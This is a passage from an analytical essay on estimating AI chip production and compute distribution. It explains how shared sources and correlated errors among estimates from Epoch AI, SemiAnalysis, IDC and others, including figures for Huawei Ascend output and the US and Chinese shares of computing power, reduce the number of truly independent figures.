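Many published figures share inputs. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of how much packaging and memory AI chips used starts from its own sales counts, so it can't independently check those counts. Epoch AI also converts OpenAI's power capacity into computing power using Nvidia's sales mix, so an error in the mix affects both the sales estimate and the OpenAI estimate.

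Analysts also use each other's work. Epoch AI's Huawei estimate for 2025, about 800,000 chips, relies mostly on SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is almost no extra evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the same 200,000 figure for Huawei as Kessler, but both work for the same department. Analysts may also talk to the same people at TSMC, server manufacturers or memory suppliers and publish similar numbers without citing anyone.

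Shared errors reduce the value of extra estimates, just as they do when an estimator adds up quarters. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*:

*effective number of independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. A few press reports aren't enough to measure the correlation precisely, but even a rough guess is better than assuming it is zero.

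The estimator can trace each figure to its original evidence and count each origin only once. This makes a large difference for Huawei. Besides the estimates already mentioned, TrendForce cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei was set to deliver over 800,000 Ascends in 2025. The figures from SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI, IDC, the Journal, Bernstein, Lutnick and Kessler average about 620,000. Removing the Commerce Department's figures because of their scope, Epoch AI's because it depends on SemiAnalysis, and the Journal's because it describes a plan leaves three, which average about 770,000.

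Even those three estimates may not be independent. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 and IDC's 812,000 differ by less than 1%. If their errors were independent and each had a 90% interval of ±20%, they would be that close only about 4% of the time. The match could be luck, but both firms might also have relied on the same contacts or on Huawei's delivery plan, which the Journal had reported before either of them published. If so, the two figures should count as one estimate, which lowers the average to about 750,000.

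Agreement can also be misleading when the figures measure different things. Patel and colleagues wrote that the United States controls more than 70% of the world's deployed computing power. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, and Pilz and colleagues found that the country had 75% of the computing performance in their dataset. The first figure measures control, the second measures where chips were delivered, and the third describes a sample that covers 10–20% of the total. A US-owned data center in Malaysia would raise the first percentage and lower the second.

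A comparison for China is more convincing because the evidence comes from different sources. IDC's total for China at the end of 2024, which Pilz and colleagues quote, is equivalent to about 730,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so China had 11% of the roughly 6.7 million installed a year earlier. Subtracting what IDC counted in China before 2022, when Epoch AI's data begin, lowers the share to 9%. Epoch AI's own estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, is about 10% for the period since 2022. The periods differ, and the first calculation uses Epoch AI's world total, so the comparison supports China's share much more than it supports the total of 20 million.
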